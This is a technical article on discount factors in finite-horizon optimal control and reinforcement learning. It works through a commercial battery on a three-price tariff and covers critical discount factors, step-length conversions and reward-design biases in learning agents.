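# Discounting in Finite-Horizon Control: What Undiscounted Sums Favour and When a Discount Factor Is Justified

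## Rewards, horizons and discount factors: the terms needed

Optimal control and reinforcement learning study sequences of decisions in which each choice changes the later options. At each time step, a controller observes a state, which is the information it has about the situation, and chooses an action. The system then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. This model is called a Markov decision process if the state contains everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action.

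One reward is seldom enough to judge a policy, so the designer needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. The simplest rule is a plain sum. The usual alternative is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a weight that is smaller for later rewards. With a finite horizon, meaning a known last step, both rules give a finite total, so the designer can choose either.

Control engineers mostly talk about minimising costs, and reinforcement learning researchers about maximising rewards. Lee (2026) notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the two are equivalent when the reward is the negative of the cost.

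### A battery on a three-price tariff

Energy storage makes a good standing example, because the true cost is a sum of money that anyone can check against a bill. Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, modelled a battery in a commercial building in Portugal that also has solar panels on its roof. The battery stores up to 200 kWh and charges or discharges at up to 200 kW. The controller decides every 15 minutes, which makes 96 steps a day, and each step at full power moves 50 kWh. The price of electricity from the grid depends on the hour:

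| Price per kWh bought | Hours | Steps per day |
|---|---|---|
| €0.09 (off-peak) | 22:00–08:00 | 40 |
| €0.10 (standard) | 08:00–10:00, 13:00–18:00 | 28 |
| €0.20 (peak) | 10:00–13:00, 18:00–22:00 | 28 |

Energy sold back to the grid earns €0.055 per kWh at any hour. The battery loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging, so 1 kWh bought and stored yields 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 kWh.

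These numbers determine most of what a sensible controller should do. A kilowatt-hour bought at night for €0.09 and used in the building at peak time replaces purchases worth €0.1805, a gain of about nine cents. The same kilowatt-hour used at the standard price replaces purchases worth €0.09025, a gain of a fortieth of a cent. Buying energy to sell it back loses money at every hour. A kilowatt-hour of surplus solar energy earns €0.055 if the building exports it at once, but saves €0.1805 if the battery stores it until the evening peak and the building can use it then.

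In the learning version of this problem, the state that Hussain and colleagues chose consists of eight numbers: the charge level, the current price, the building's demand, the solar output, and two numbers each for the time of day and the day of the year. The action is a number between −1 and 1 that translates into charging or discharging power. If the building buys b kWh in step t at price p and sells s kWh, the reward in euros is

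$$r_t = -(p_t\, b_t - 0.055\, s_t).$$

The model leaves out battery wear.

### Adding up the rewards

An episode is one run of the task from start to end, for instance one day of battery operation. The return is the total of its rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the undiscounted return is

$$G = r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_{T-1},$$

and with T = 96 this is simply the day's electricity bill with a minus sign in front. The discounted return uses a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

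$$G^{(\gamma)} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}.$$

A reward k steps away thus counts γ to the power k times its face value. Setting γ = 1 gives back the plain sum. Setting γ = 0 leaves only the immediate reward, and researchers call a controller of that kind myopic. (Many textbooks number the first reward 1 where these formulas have 0, which changes nothing of substance.)

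The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), expresses the discount factor as a number of steps. Over an infinite future, the weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), so a discounted controller gives the whole future the same total weight as an undiscounted sum gives to 1/(1−γ) steps. This is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting by γ also amounts to assuming that the task has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step. Such a task lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

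The effective horizon is measured in steps, and a step can be any length. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 25 hours for the battery and ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. A reader therefore needs the step length as well as the discount factor to tell how far ahead a controller looks.

### Values, and working backwards from the end

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. A value function gives this number for every state, under either a particular policy or the best possible one. Values are useful because the return is recursive. The return from step t equals the reward at step t plus γ times the return from step t + 1, so anyone who knows the values at step t + 1 can calculate those at step t.

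In a task with a known last step, this allows an exact solution. The designer first assigns a terminal value to each state in which the horizon might end, for example a worth for the energy left in the battery, or zero. The calculation then runs backwards, one step at a time:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, V_{t+1}(s') \,\big], \qquad t = T-1, \ldots, 0.$$

Here s is the current state, a ranges over the available actions, s′ is the state that follows, and 𝔼 is the average over whatever is uncertain. The action that achieves the maximum is the best one to take in state s at step t. Richard Bellman named the method dynamic programming, and the equation is named after him.

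To illustrate the recursion, suppose the battery holds 10 kWh at 17:30, the horizon ends at 18:15, and any energy left then has no value. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the controller must either release all the energy in a single step or hold it. After losses, 9.5 kWh reach the building, saving €0.95 at the standard price before 18:00 or €1.90 at the peak price afterwards.

The calculation starts with the last step, at 18:00. Releasing the energy saves €1.90 and holding it saves nothing, so the stored energy is worth €1.90. At 17:45 the controller compares €0.95 now with γ × €1.90. At 17:30 it compares €0.95 with γ times the value calculated for 17:45. With γ = 1, waiting is worth more both times, so the controller holds the energy until the peak hour. With γ = 0.6, far lower than a designer would use here, waiting at 17:45 is worth €1.14 and is still better, but waiting at 17:30 is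 worth only 0.6 × €1.14 = €0.68. The controller therefore releases the energy at 17:30, and the building's bill is €0.95 higher than necessary. The controller maximised its total exactly, but that total differs from the bill.

### Four kinds of task

How a task ends determines which totals make sense for it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists four cases.

In a task of fixed length, the number of terms in the plain sum is known before the start, so Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* allows γ = 1. The best action can depend on how many steps remain as well as on the physical situation. If leftover energy has no value, a battery holding 10 kWh with one step left should release it even at a low price, but the same battery should wait if a peak period is still ahead.

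Other tasks end when a particular event occurs. A game stops when a player loses, and a battery test might run until the cells have lost a fifth of their capacity. The length varies between episodes, and the controller's actions can shorten or prolong it. The undiscounted sum still works if the event is sure to come soon enough for the expected total to be finite.

When a task has no end, the undiscounted sum of rewards may be unable to rank policies. For example, a policy that earns €1 per step forever and one that earns €2 both have an infinite total. One remedy is a discount factor γ below 1, which keeps the total finite as long as the rewards are bounded. For €1 per step, the discounted total is 1/(1−γ) euros. Under standard assumptions, a single policy that ignores the time step is then optimal, because infinitely many steps always remain.

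The other remedy for an endless task is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run:

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{N-1} \,\big].$$

The long-run average reward weights all steps equally, as the plain sum does, and needs no γ. Rewards that a policy collects only in a finite number of initial steps do not affect this average.

Real systems do not always fit only one of these cases. A battery keeps operating past midnight, so dividing its operation into days is a convenience. Hussain and colleagues used two divisions in one study. Their exact optimiser solved 96-step days one after another and carried the remaining charge from each day to the next, while their learning controller trained on a simulation that ran for the whole year, 35,040 steps, before it reset.

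### Planning with a model and learning from experience

The backward recursion needs a value for every combination of charge, hour, demand and weather. That table soon becomes too large to compute, and often nobody knows the probabilities needed to compute it. Most practical controllers therefore approximate the recursion by planning or by learning.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions over a planning horizon, a limited number of steps starting from the state just measured. The controller carries out the first action, or the first few, then measures the state again and replans.

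An actor-critic learner trains two functions, usually neural networks, from experience. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future return. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to better results than the critic's estimate.

These approaches differ in how they account for reward beyond the next few steps. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) observes that planning over a short horizon is myopic because it does not by itself predict long-term reward. A terminal value can account for that later reward. The critic is meant to estimate long-term return directly, but it has to learn this estimate, and most critics learn it by bootstrapping.

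Bootstrapping means updating an estimate of future return from the estimate at the next state, without waiting for the episode to finish. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner applies

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\big],$$

where η is a small step size, so an error in the value of s′ leaks into the value of s.

### What the designer wants and what the algorithm uses

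The symbol γ appears in both the definition of the discounted return and the bootstrapping update, but it need not mean the same thing in each. Much confusion about discounting comes from assuming that it must.

An objective discount is part of what the designer wants maximised. For example, an investor who prefers €100 today to €100 in ten years would keep that discount even with a perfect optimiser. A training discount is a setting inside the learning algorithm, like the step size η. A designer who wants the lowest total bill may still train with γ = 0.99 because it makes learning steadier, but would drop the discount if given an exact solver. A project can have both kinds of discount, with different values.

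In the battery study, for example, Hussain and colleagues set out to minimise a plain sum of euros, so their objective discount is 1. They trained their actor-critic learner with γ = 0.999 rather than 0.99 because the lower value can bias a policy towards short-term decisions. They judged the learner by its undiscounted bill for the year, which was higher than the bill with no battery, though they attributed this to causes other than the discount.

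This mismatch is common practice. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes it for Atari video games, a long-standing benchmark for learning algorithms. The agents train on a discounted return, but the published scores are undiscounted totals per episode. Castro points out that changing an algorithm's discount factor changes which policy is optimal, and that the theory gives no basis for preferring one of these policies to another. The undiscounted score provides a standard that doesn't depend on the training discount factor. He asks researchers to report both γ_train and γ_eval, and to use the same γ_eval for every algorithm they compare. For Atari, γ_eval would normally be 1.

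Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates a performance metric, which may be an undiscounted sum over a finite horizon, from a learning metric, which has its own discount factor. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but acknowledges that with neural networks a value below 1 generally gives much more stable performance, even when the objective is undiscounted.

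Economists first used discounting to express preferences between money or consumption at different dates, and Paul Samuelson gave it its standard mathematical form in 1937. Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s and Ronald Howard's 1960 book on Markov decision processes made it part of control theory, where it also kept infinite sums finite. Deep reinforcement learning then made it a default. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used γ = 0.99 for the Atari-playing system that brought the field wide attention in 2015. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) calls 0.99 the most common choice in many simulated robot tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which addresses a quite different problem, calls it the default. The Atari system made about 15 decisions per second, so its effective horizon of 100 steps lasted roughly seven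 seconds. In the battery problem, 100 steps last a little more than a day.

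## How much weight a discount gives each time step

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but rewards beyond that horizon still count. A reward 100 steps away has 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 300 steps away has 5%. A designer judging a discount for a task of known length therefore needs to know these weights.

### Weights over a day and over a year

In a day of 96 steps, the first step has weight 1 and the last has weight γ⁹⁵, which is 0.38 for γ = 0.99 and 0.91 for γ = 0.999. Hussain and colleagues made almost the same calculation, with γ⁹⁶, when they chose γ = 0.999 for their battery learner.

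It also helps to know how much of the total weight falls early in the episode. The weights of the first m steps add up to (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ), so the share of the first m steps out of T is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{m}}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

The first quarter of a 96-step day (m = 24) carries 71% of the total weight at γ = 0.95 and 35% at γ = 0.99. Without a discount it carries 25%, because every step has equal weight. The table adds a day of 288 five-minute steps and a year of 8,760 hourly steps. Each cell gives the last step's weight relative to the first, then the first quarter's share of the total weight.

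| γ | Day, 96 steps | Day, 288 steps | Year, 8,760 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8%; 71% | under 0.001%; 98% | practically 0; 100% |
| 0.99 | 38%; 35% | 5.6%; 55% | practically 0; 100% |
| 0.999 | 91%; 26% | 75%; 28% | 0.02%; 89% |
| 0.9999 | 99%; 25% | 97%; 25% | 42%; 34% |
| 1 | 100%; 25% | 100%; 25% | 100%; 25% |

A discount factor that is mild for one task can be drastic for another. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps over a year, 99% of the weight falls in the first 19 days. The two middle columns of the table also differ considerably, although both describe a single day.

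### When storing energy looks worthwhile

Weights affect a decision only if its consequences fall at different times. Charging a battery is such a decision, since the cost comes now and the saving later. Suppose the controller buys 1 kWh at price b and the building uses it k steps later, when the grid price is p. With e for the round-trip efficiency, the purchase looks worthwhile only if

$$\gamma^{k}\, e\, p > b, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k < \frac{\ln(e\,p/b)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

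With the Portuguese tariff, b is €0.09 at night and e p is €0.1805 at the peak, about twice as much, so buying at night looks worthwhile until the discount has roughly halved the saving. The next table gives the longest delay at which buying still looks worthwhile at the night price and at the standard price of €0.10.

| γ | Bought at €0.09 | Bought at €0.10 | Peak steps per day left without stored energy |
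|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 695 steps | 590 steps | 0 of 28 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 58 steps | 0 of 28 |
| 0.95 | 13 steps | 11 steps | 6 of 28 |
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 5 steps | 18 of 28 |

We calculated the last column by working through the day with a controller that exactly minimises the discounted bill. For simplicity, we assume that there is no surplus solar energy and that the building draws a steady 20 kW, so the battery has enough capacity to cover both peaks.

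With γ = 0.99, the controller does not buy energy for the next evening's peak at 22:00, when the night price begins, because that peak is 80 steps away and the limit is 69. Waiting costs nothing, because the price stays at €0.09 until 08:00. At 07:45, the last night-price step, the morning peak is 9 steps away and the evening peak 41, both within the limit. For the morning peak, the controller buys at the end of the night instead of at the beginning, and the bill does not change.

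The evening peak is different because the controller has a later chance to buy electricity for it, at 17:45, when the price is €0.10 per kilowatt-hour. At 07:45 that price is 40 steps away and is discounted to €0.067, so the controller waits and pays a cent more per kilowatt-hour than it would have at night. The evening peak requires about 89 kWh of purchases, so the delay costs about 89 cents a day. With γ = 0.999, the afternoon price is discounted only to €0.096, and the controller correctly buys at night.

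With γ = 0.95 the losses are larger. Even for the morning peak, the controller now waits until just before 10:00 and buys at the standard price. It then stores only enough energy for the next 11 steps. Energy bought at 09:45 lasts until 12:45 in the morning peak, and energy bought at 17:45 lasts until 20:45 in the evening peak. After those times the building buys from the grid at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, although stored night energy would have cost just under €0.10 per kilowatt-hour delivered. The six uncovered steps use 30 kWh at 20 kW, so the loss is about €3 a day. At γ = 0.9 it is about €9.

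A discount therefore doesn't raise the bill if it only delays a purchase within a period of constant price. It raises the bill if the purchase moves into a higher-priced period, and raises it much more if the controller doesn't make the trade at all.

### Why late decisions need not suffer

The storage rule describes a controller that is equally biased towards the near future at every decision. The controller weights consequences by how far ahead they are, at both 07:45 and 17:45.

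Scoring a whole episode from its start introduces another bias, because it gives late events a low weight. With γ = 0.95, a euro saved at 18:00 counts for only 19% of a euro saved at 10:00. This does not make an optimal controller neglect the evening. When it chooses an action at step t, the factor γ^t multiplies the remaining return of every option equally, so it does not change which option is best. The backward recursion does not use this factor.

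The low weight of late steps matters when the controller cannot be optimal everywhere, for example because one setting has to serve several situations. Suppose a simple battery rule discharges at the same fixed power in both peaks, and the designer must choose between two power levels:

| Power level | Saved in the morning peak | Saved in the evening peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4 | €2 | €6 |
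| High | €1 | €6 | €7 |

The high level gives the lower bill. But with γ = 0.99, an evening euro counts for 72% of a morning euro, and the low level scores slightly higher. The designer would need γ above about 0.991 for the high level to score higher. A rule with a separate setting for each peak would avoid the conflict under any discount.

The same conflict can arise with neural networks, since the same parameters determine the actions in all states. It can also arise when a controller's state doesn't include the number of steps remaining. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) notes that adding this number to the state solves the problem.

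### The critical discount factor

How close to 1 must γ be for the discount to do no harm? The simplest case is a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after k steps. The undiscounted sum favours waiting. The discounted controller also waits if 2γ^k exceeds 1, so γ has to be greater than 2^(−1/k). This threshold is the critical discount factor of the problem. It depends on the delay and on the ratio of the two rewards:

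| Later reward (against 1 now) | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.9928 |
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.9905 | 0.9990 |
| 1.01 | 0.990 | 0.9990 | 0.9999 |

The closer the two rewards are in size, the closer the threshold discount factor is to 1. For a delayed reward of 2 to be preferred to an immediate reward of 1, the effective horizon has to be at least about 1.4 times the delay. For a delayed reward of 1.01, it has to be at least about 100 times the delay, because even a slight discount cancels a 1% gain.

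The battery has a near-tie of this kind because using night energy at the standard price gains only a fortieth of a cent. A controller will hold that energy from 07:45 until 09:45 only if γ is above 0.99965, which means an effective horizon of 30 days for a two-hour delay. The critical discount factor for the whole day is therefore at least 0.99965. A γ slightly below the critical value loses almost no money, so this threshold alone is a poor guide to the cost of discounting.

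Every problem with a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor. Each policy's discounted return is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each step. The difference between two policies' returns is also a polynomial, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Between the largest such value below 1 and 1 itself, the ranking of the two policies does not change. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, some γ below 1 lies above the switching points of every pair.

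If two policies have the same undiscounted sum, discounting usually favours the one that collects its rewards earlier. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to train a language model to give correct but short answers. With γ close enough to 1, the best policy gives the shortest answers among the policies with the highest success rate. With a lower γ, the best policy may give up some accuracy for brevity.

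David Blackwell proved the original result in 1962, for endless tasks. He showed that some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also maximises the long-run average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the corresponding threshold for γ, above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is Blackwell optimal.

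### Why the threshold is hard to know in advance

The preferred policy can change more than once as γ rises, so raising γ until the policy stops changing may not find the critical discount factor. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example called the hazard fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². The left branch is better for γ below 0.28, the right branch between 0.28 and 0.72, and the left branch again above 0.72. A designer who tried only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would prefer the right branch every time, even though its undiscounted total is lower. In the paper's other example, the trap-jackpot fork, the choice is between 10 now and 200 four steps later, and the preference switches only once, just below γ = 0.5.

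There is no general limit on the number of switches. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed how to build, for any even number of chosen values of γ, a problem in which the better of two policies changes at exactly those values. For any given finite problem, however, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of discount factors divides into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. We cannot tell from the policy alone whether the current segment is the last one.

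The threshold also depends on facts that a designer may not have. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Staying has the larger discounted sum if ε exceeds γ^H. For H = 100, the agent needs γ above 0.955 if ε is 0.01, and above 0.993 if ε is 0.5. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a large enough γ. Denis proved that if the designer knows only two of the three, then for any γ chosen in advance, some problem that fits the known facts has a higher threshold.

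The same kind of distraction can occur in finite-horizon tasks. Tessler and Mannor used a small grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, except in a puddle, where a step gives −0.5. Below a critical discount factor of about 0.7, the best discounted policy is to stay in the puddle, for a total of −11, whereas walking to the goal gives −6.5. Their paper is about learning with a γ below this threshold.

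A γ above the threshold may not be enough for a learner that only estimates values. Just above the threshold, the right policy and its closest rival have almost the same discounted value, and a small estimation error can reverse their order. Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy with high probability. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold of about 0.847, all five runs settled on the wrong policy after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85, all five found the right one after about 100 billion steps. The experiment is tiny, and in both cases the gap between the policies' values was far smaller than the error the algorithm was allowed, so the guarantee did not cover finding the right policy even at 0.85. The result still illustrates why a designer would want a margin above the threshold.

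For endless tasks, Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a value of γ that is safe for every problem of a given size, so no search is needed. Their formula uses the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. The value is extremely close to 1. For two states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the formula gives 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁸, an effective horizon of 26 million steps.

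*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves on such bounds, but also constructs small problems whose thresholds are extreme. In one family, the controller can do nothing, or accept a loss for a small chance of reaching a state that yields a reward of 1 per step forever. With five states, a loss of 3 per attempt and a success rate of one in ten thousand, the discounted sum favours trying only if the effective horizon exceeds about 30,000 steps. Each additional state in the chain multiplies that figure by ten. These are worst cases, and the threshold for a battery on a known tariff is far less extreme. But they show that no single value of γ is both safe for every problem and practical, since many solution methods need more computation as γ approaches 1.

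### A single reward at a fixed final step

In some tasks the discount changes no ranking at all. Suppose an electric bus must be full when it leaves the depot, and the controller receives 1 at the last step if it is and 0 otherwise. There are no other rewards. If the last step is always step H, the expected discounted return is

$$\gamma^{H} \times \text{probability of success}.$$

Every policy's score contains the same factor γ^H, so the policy with the highest probability of success scores highest under any γ above 0. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved this for tasks with one or several agents. The discount does shrink the scores, so with H = 96 and γ = 0.95, a policy that is certain to succeed scores only 0.007.

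The result depends on both conditions. If the controller also pays for electricity at earlier steps, the discount shrinks the final reward relative to those costs. With γ = 0.95, a €50 penalty for a bus that is not fully charged, applied at the last of 96 steps, counts for 38 cents at the start, so the controller may save on electricity instead of fully charging the bus.

If the episode ends as soon as the task succeeds, the reward no longer arrives at a fixed step, and the discount favours early success. With γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, always at step 10, scores 0.72, while one that succeeds 90% of the time, always at step 96, scores 0.34. The less reliable policy therefore scores higher. Adalat and colleagues note that γ = 1 removes this bias. They also show that a discount with γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted score within ξ of the true probability of success.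 To keep the difference to at most one percentage point over 96 steps, γ has to be at least 0.9999.

### Changing the step length

A discount factor applies at every step, so if a designer replaces 15-minute steps with 5-minute steps and leaves γ at 0.99, the weight on the last step of the day drops from 38% to 5.6% (first table). To keep the same weight at the same time of day, the designer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one, which gives 0.99^(1/3) = 0.9967 for 5-minute steps and 0.99⁴ = 0.961 for hourly steps.

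Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, used a slightly different conversion. In a rotating detonation engine, one or more detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber and burn the fuel. They trained controllers in a simplified simulation to change the number of waves quickly by adjusting the injection pressure. They wanted to compare controllers that acted at different intervals, from 0.25 to 8 time units. (In a laboratory engine, one time unit would be about 49 microseconds.) With the same γ, a longer interval gives a longer effective horizon in physical time. At γ = 0.99, the horizon would have ranged from 25 time units for the shortest interval to 800 for the longest.

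They therefore fixed the physical horizon T_h and calculated γ from the action interval Δt:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\Delta t}{T_h}.$$

The effective horizon is then T_h/Δt steps, which lasts T_h for any Δt. For controllers that set the pressure separately in different segments of the ring, Holme and colleagues chose T_h = 10, so γ ranged from 0.975 for the shortest Δt to 0.2 for the longest. A wave takes about 3.7 time units to go around the chamber, and the fuel behind it takes 1 to 10 time units to recover, so this horizon covers the recovery. They report that these controllers trained better this way than with a fixed γ. A controller that could only change the pressure everywhere at once acted every 10 time units and influenced the engine more slowly. For this controller they chose T_h = 100, which gives γ = 0.9.

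Even with a constant physical horizon, the difficulty of the learning problem varies with the interval. With T_h = 10, the horizon contains 40 actions at the shortest interval and little more than one at the longest. The more actions it contains, the harder it is for the learner to work out which of them led to a good result.

The two conversions give nearly the same discount factor when the step is short compared with the horizon. For the battery's γ = 0.999 at 15 minutes, the horizon is 250 hours, and both give 0.996 for hourly steps. They diverge when a step takes up much of the horizon. In the detonation study, a reward 8 time units away has a weight of 0.44 with the shortest action interval and 0.2 with the longest. Raising 0.975 to the power 32 for the longest interval would have kept the weight at 0.44, but would have lengthened the effective horizon from 10 time units to about 14.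 The power rule preserves the weight of a reward at a given time, while the formula with T_h preserves the length of the effective horizon. The formula also requires a step shorter than T_h, because γ falls to zero when the two are equal.

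## What an undiscounted sum rewards, and what it ignores

With γ = 1, a euro spent at 23:00 counts as much as a euro spent at 01:00 the same day. The best policy therefore accepts any early cost that brings a larger gain later, however long the wait. Over a year-long episode, an exact optimiser spends €10 in January to save €10.01 in December, because doing so raises the total.

Cooling a building in advance is a typical case of paying early to save later. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) simulated an office in Brisbane over three hot days. Electricity cost 0.08 Australian dollars per kWh from 11:00 to 16:00 and 0.48 from 16:00 to 21:00. A fixed setting of 24 °C cost 13.31 dollars. A hand-tuned rule cooled the office to 22 °C in the cheap hours and let it warm to 25 °C in the expensive ones. The extra cooling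 raised costs hours before it lowered them, but the total bill fell to 11.70 dollars. A learned controller arrived at the same strategy but applied it less strongly, and its bill was 12.56 dollars.

An undiscounted optimiser also takes even very small gains. On the Portuguese tariff, it would pass 100 kWh of night energy through the battery to save two and a half cents at the standard price. This trade is correct in a model that leaves out battery wear, but it would be foolish with a real battery. Adding the cost of wear to the reward fixes this directly, whereas a discount would suppress the trade only by chance.

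### Order and timing

A plain sum does not change if the same rewards arrive in a different order. A day that costs €1 in the morning and €5 in the evening scores the same as a day with those amounts swapped. If several schedules tie for the best total, the solver may return any of them. On the Portuguese tariff, for example, it may fill the battery at 22:00 or just before 08:00. A designer who wants the battery to spend less time full has to include a cost for the time it spends full.

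The undiscounted sum is also the same no matter when the controller reaches a goal that gives a one-time reward. *Exercises 06*, a problem sheet from the Technical University of Munich, describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. After some training, the robot shows no improvement.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for escaping a maze, and each episode lasts at most 96 steps. A robot that wanders at random, with a 5% chance of finding the exit at each step, escapes in 99.3% of episodes, after about 20 steps on average, so its expected return is 0.993. A robot that knows the maze and always leaves in four steps scores 1. It is about five times as fast, but its score is less than 1% higher. Without a time limit, both robots would score 1. To reward speed, the designer would have to add a discount or a penalty for each step.

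An undiscounted sum rewards speed if the time saved can be used to earn more reward. A robot that can deliver several parcels in one episode earns more by delivering each one quickly.

### When the controller can change the length of the episode

If the controller's actions can shorten or prolong the episode, the sign of the per-step reward matters. Suppose a delivery robot receives 0.1 for every step it stays on its route and 5 for delivering its parcel, which ends the episode. The episode lasts at most 96 steps.

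| Behaviour | Reward from steps | Reward for delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at step 20 | 2.0 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Never deliver | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Circle, then deliver at step 96 | 9.6 | 5 | 14.6 |

The designer probably meant the small reward as encouragement, but it makes prompt delivery score lowest of the three. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 does not fix this, since late delivery still scores 8.1 and prompt delivery 6.0.

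Negative rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose a heating controller's reward is minus its electricity cost, and the simulation stops if the room becomes too cold. Heating the room all day costs €0.05 per step, for a total reward of −€4.80. If the controller leaves the heating off, the episode ends after 12 steps with a total reward of zero. The controller therefore learns to let the room go cold. To prevent this, the designer can let the simulation continue, or penalise ending it early by more than €4.80.

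A simple test is to add a constant to every reward. If every day lasts 96 steps, adding six cents per step raises every policy's total by €5.76 and doesn't change their ranking. In the heating example, the policy that heats all day gains €5.76 and now scores €0.96, while the policy that ends the episode after 12 steps gains only €0.72. This makes heating the better policy, although the six cents have nothing to do with heating.

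Researchers have documented both effects in imitation learning, where a learner tries to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. The learner's reward is commonly −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that it can make a learner avoid finishing its task.

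In their smallest example, the expert walks from a first position to a second and then to the goal. The first step earns 0.30 and the final step earns 0.48, for a total of 0.78. The learner may also walk back from the second position to the first. The expert never does this, so the step back earns about zero, but it lets the learner repeat the first step. Each loop therefore adds 0.30, and a route with one loop totals 1.08. With γ = 0.99 the loop still scores higher, and with these rewards the direct route is better only for γ below about 0.73.

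Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with an untrained discriminator that always output D = 0.5. Every step therefore earned the same positive reward, and training used no expert data. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because much of the score in this task comes from staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

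Another common formula, log(D), is never positive, so it encourages the learner to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Both arise because the algorithms implicitly give the state after the episode ends a reward of zero, which is worse than further positive rewards and better than further negative ones. Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by learning a reward for that state too, and the arm then learned its tasks.

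### Why the best action depends on the time left

When an episode ends at a fixed step, an investment has only the remaining steps to pay off. Suppose cleaning a dusty solar array costs €20 and then earns €0.50 a day until the end of a 365-day episode. Cleaning is worthwhile only if more than 40 days remain, so it is best to clean on day 100 but not on day 340, even if the array is equally dusty on both days.

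A discounted task that never ends has no such cut-off. Cleaning is worth 0.5/(1−γ) euros on any day, so the controller should clean if γ is above 0.975. For finite tasks, where the date does matter, *Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework* (Jones and Peet, 2018) defines a policy as a function of both the state and the time.

Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derived a formula for how effort should change over a fixed period. Their agent is a neural network that learns a task for a time T. At each moment it earns its current performance P(t) and pays βμ² for learning at rate μ, where β sets the price of effort. For γ = 1, the best rate is

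$$\mu^*(t) = \sqrt{\frac{P(T) - P(t)}{\beta}},$$

where P(T) is the performance the agent will reach at the end under the best schedule. Effort is greatest at the start, when the agent may pay more than it earns. Once the agent has made three quarters of its eventual improvement, the rate has halved and the cost of effort has fallen to a quarter. At time T the rate is zero, because further improvement would have no time to pay off. More remaining time generally allows a higher P(T), so two agents with the same current performance should learn at different rates if one has longer left.

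Some of this dependence on time may be unwanted. If the solar array will still be used after day 365, neglecting it in the last 40 days is a mistake caused by the choice of end date, as is draining a battery at midnight.

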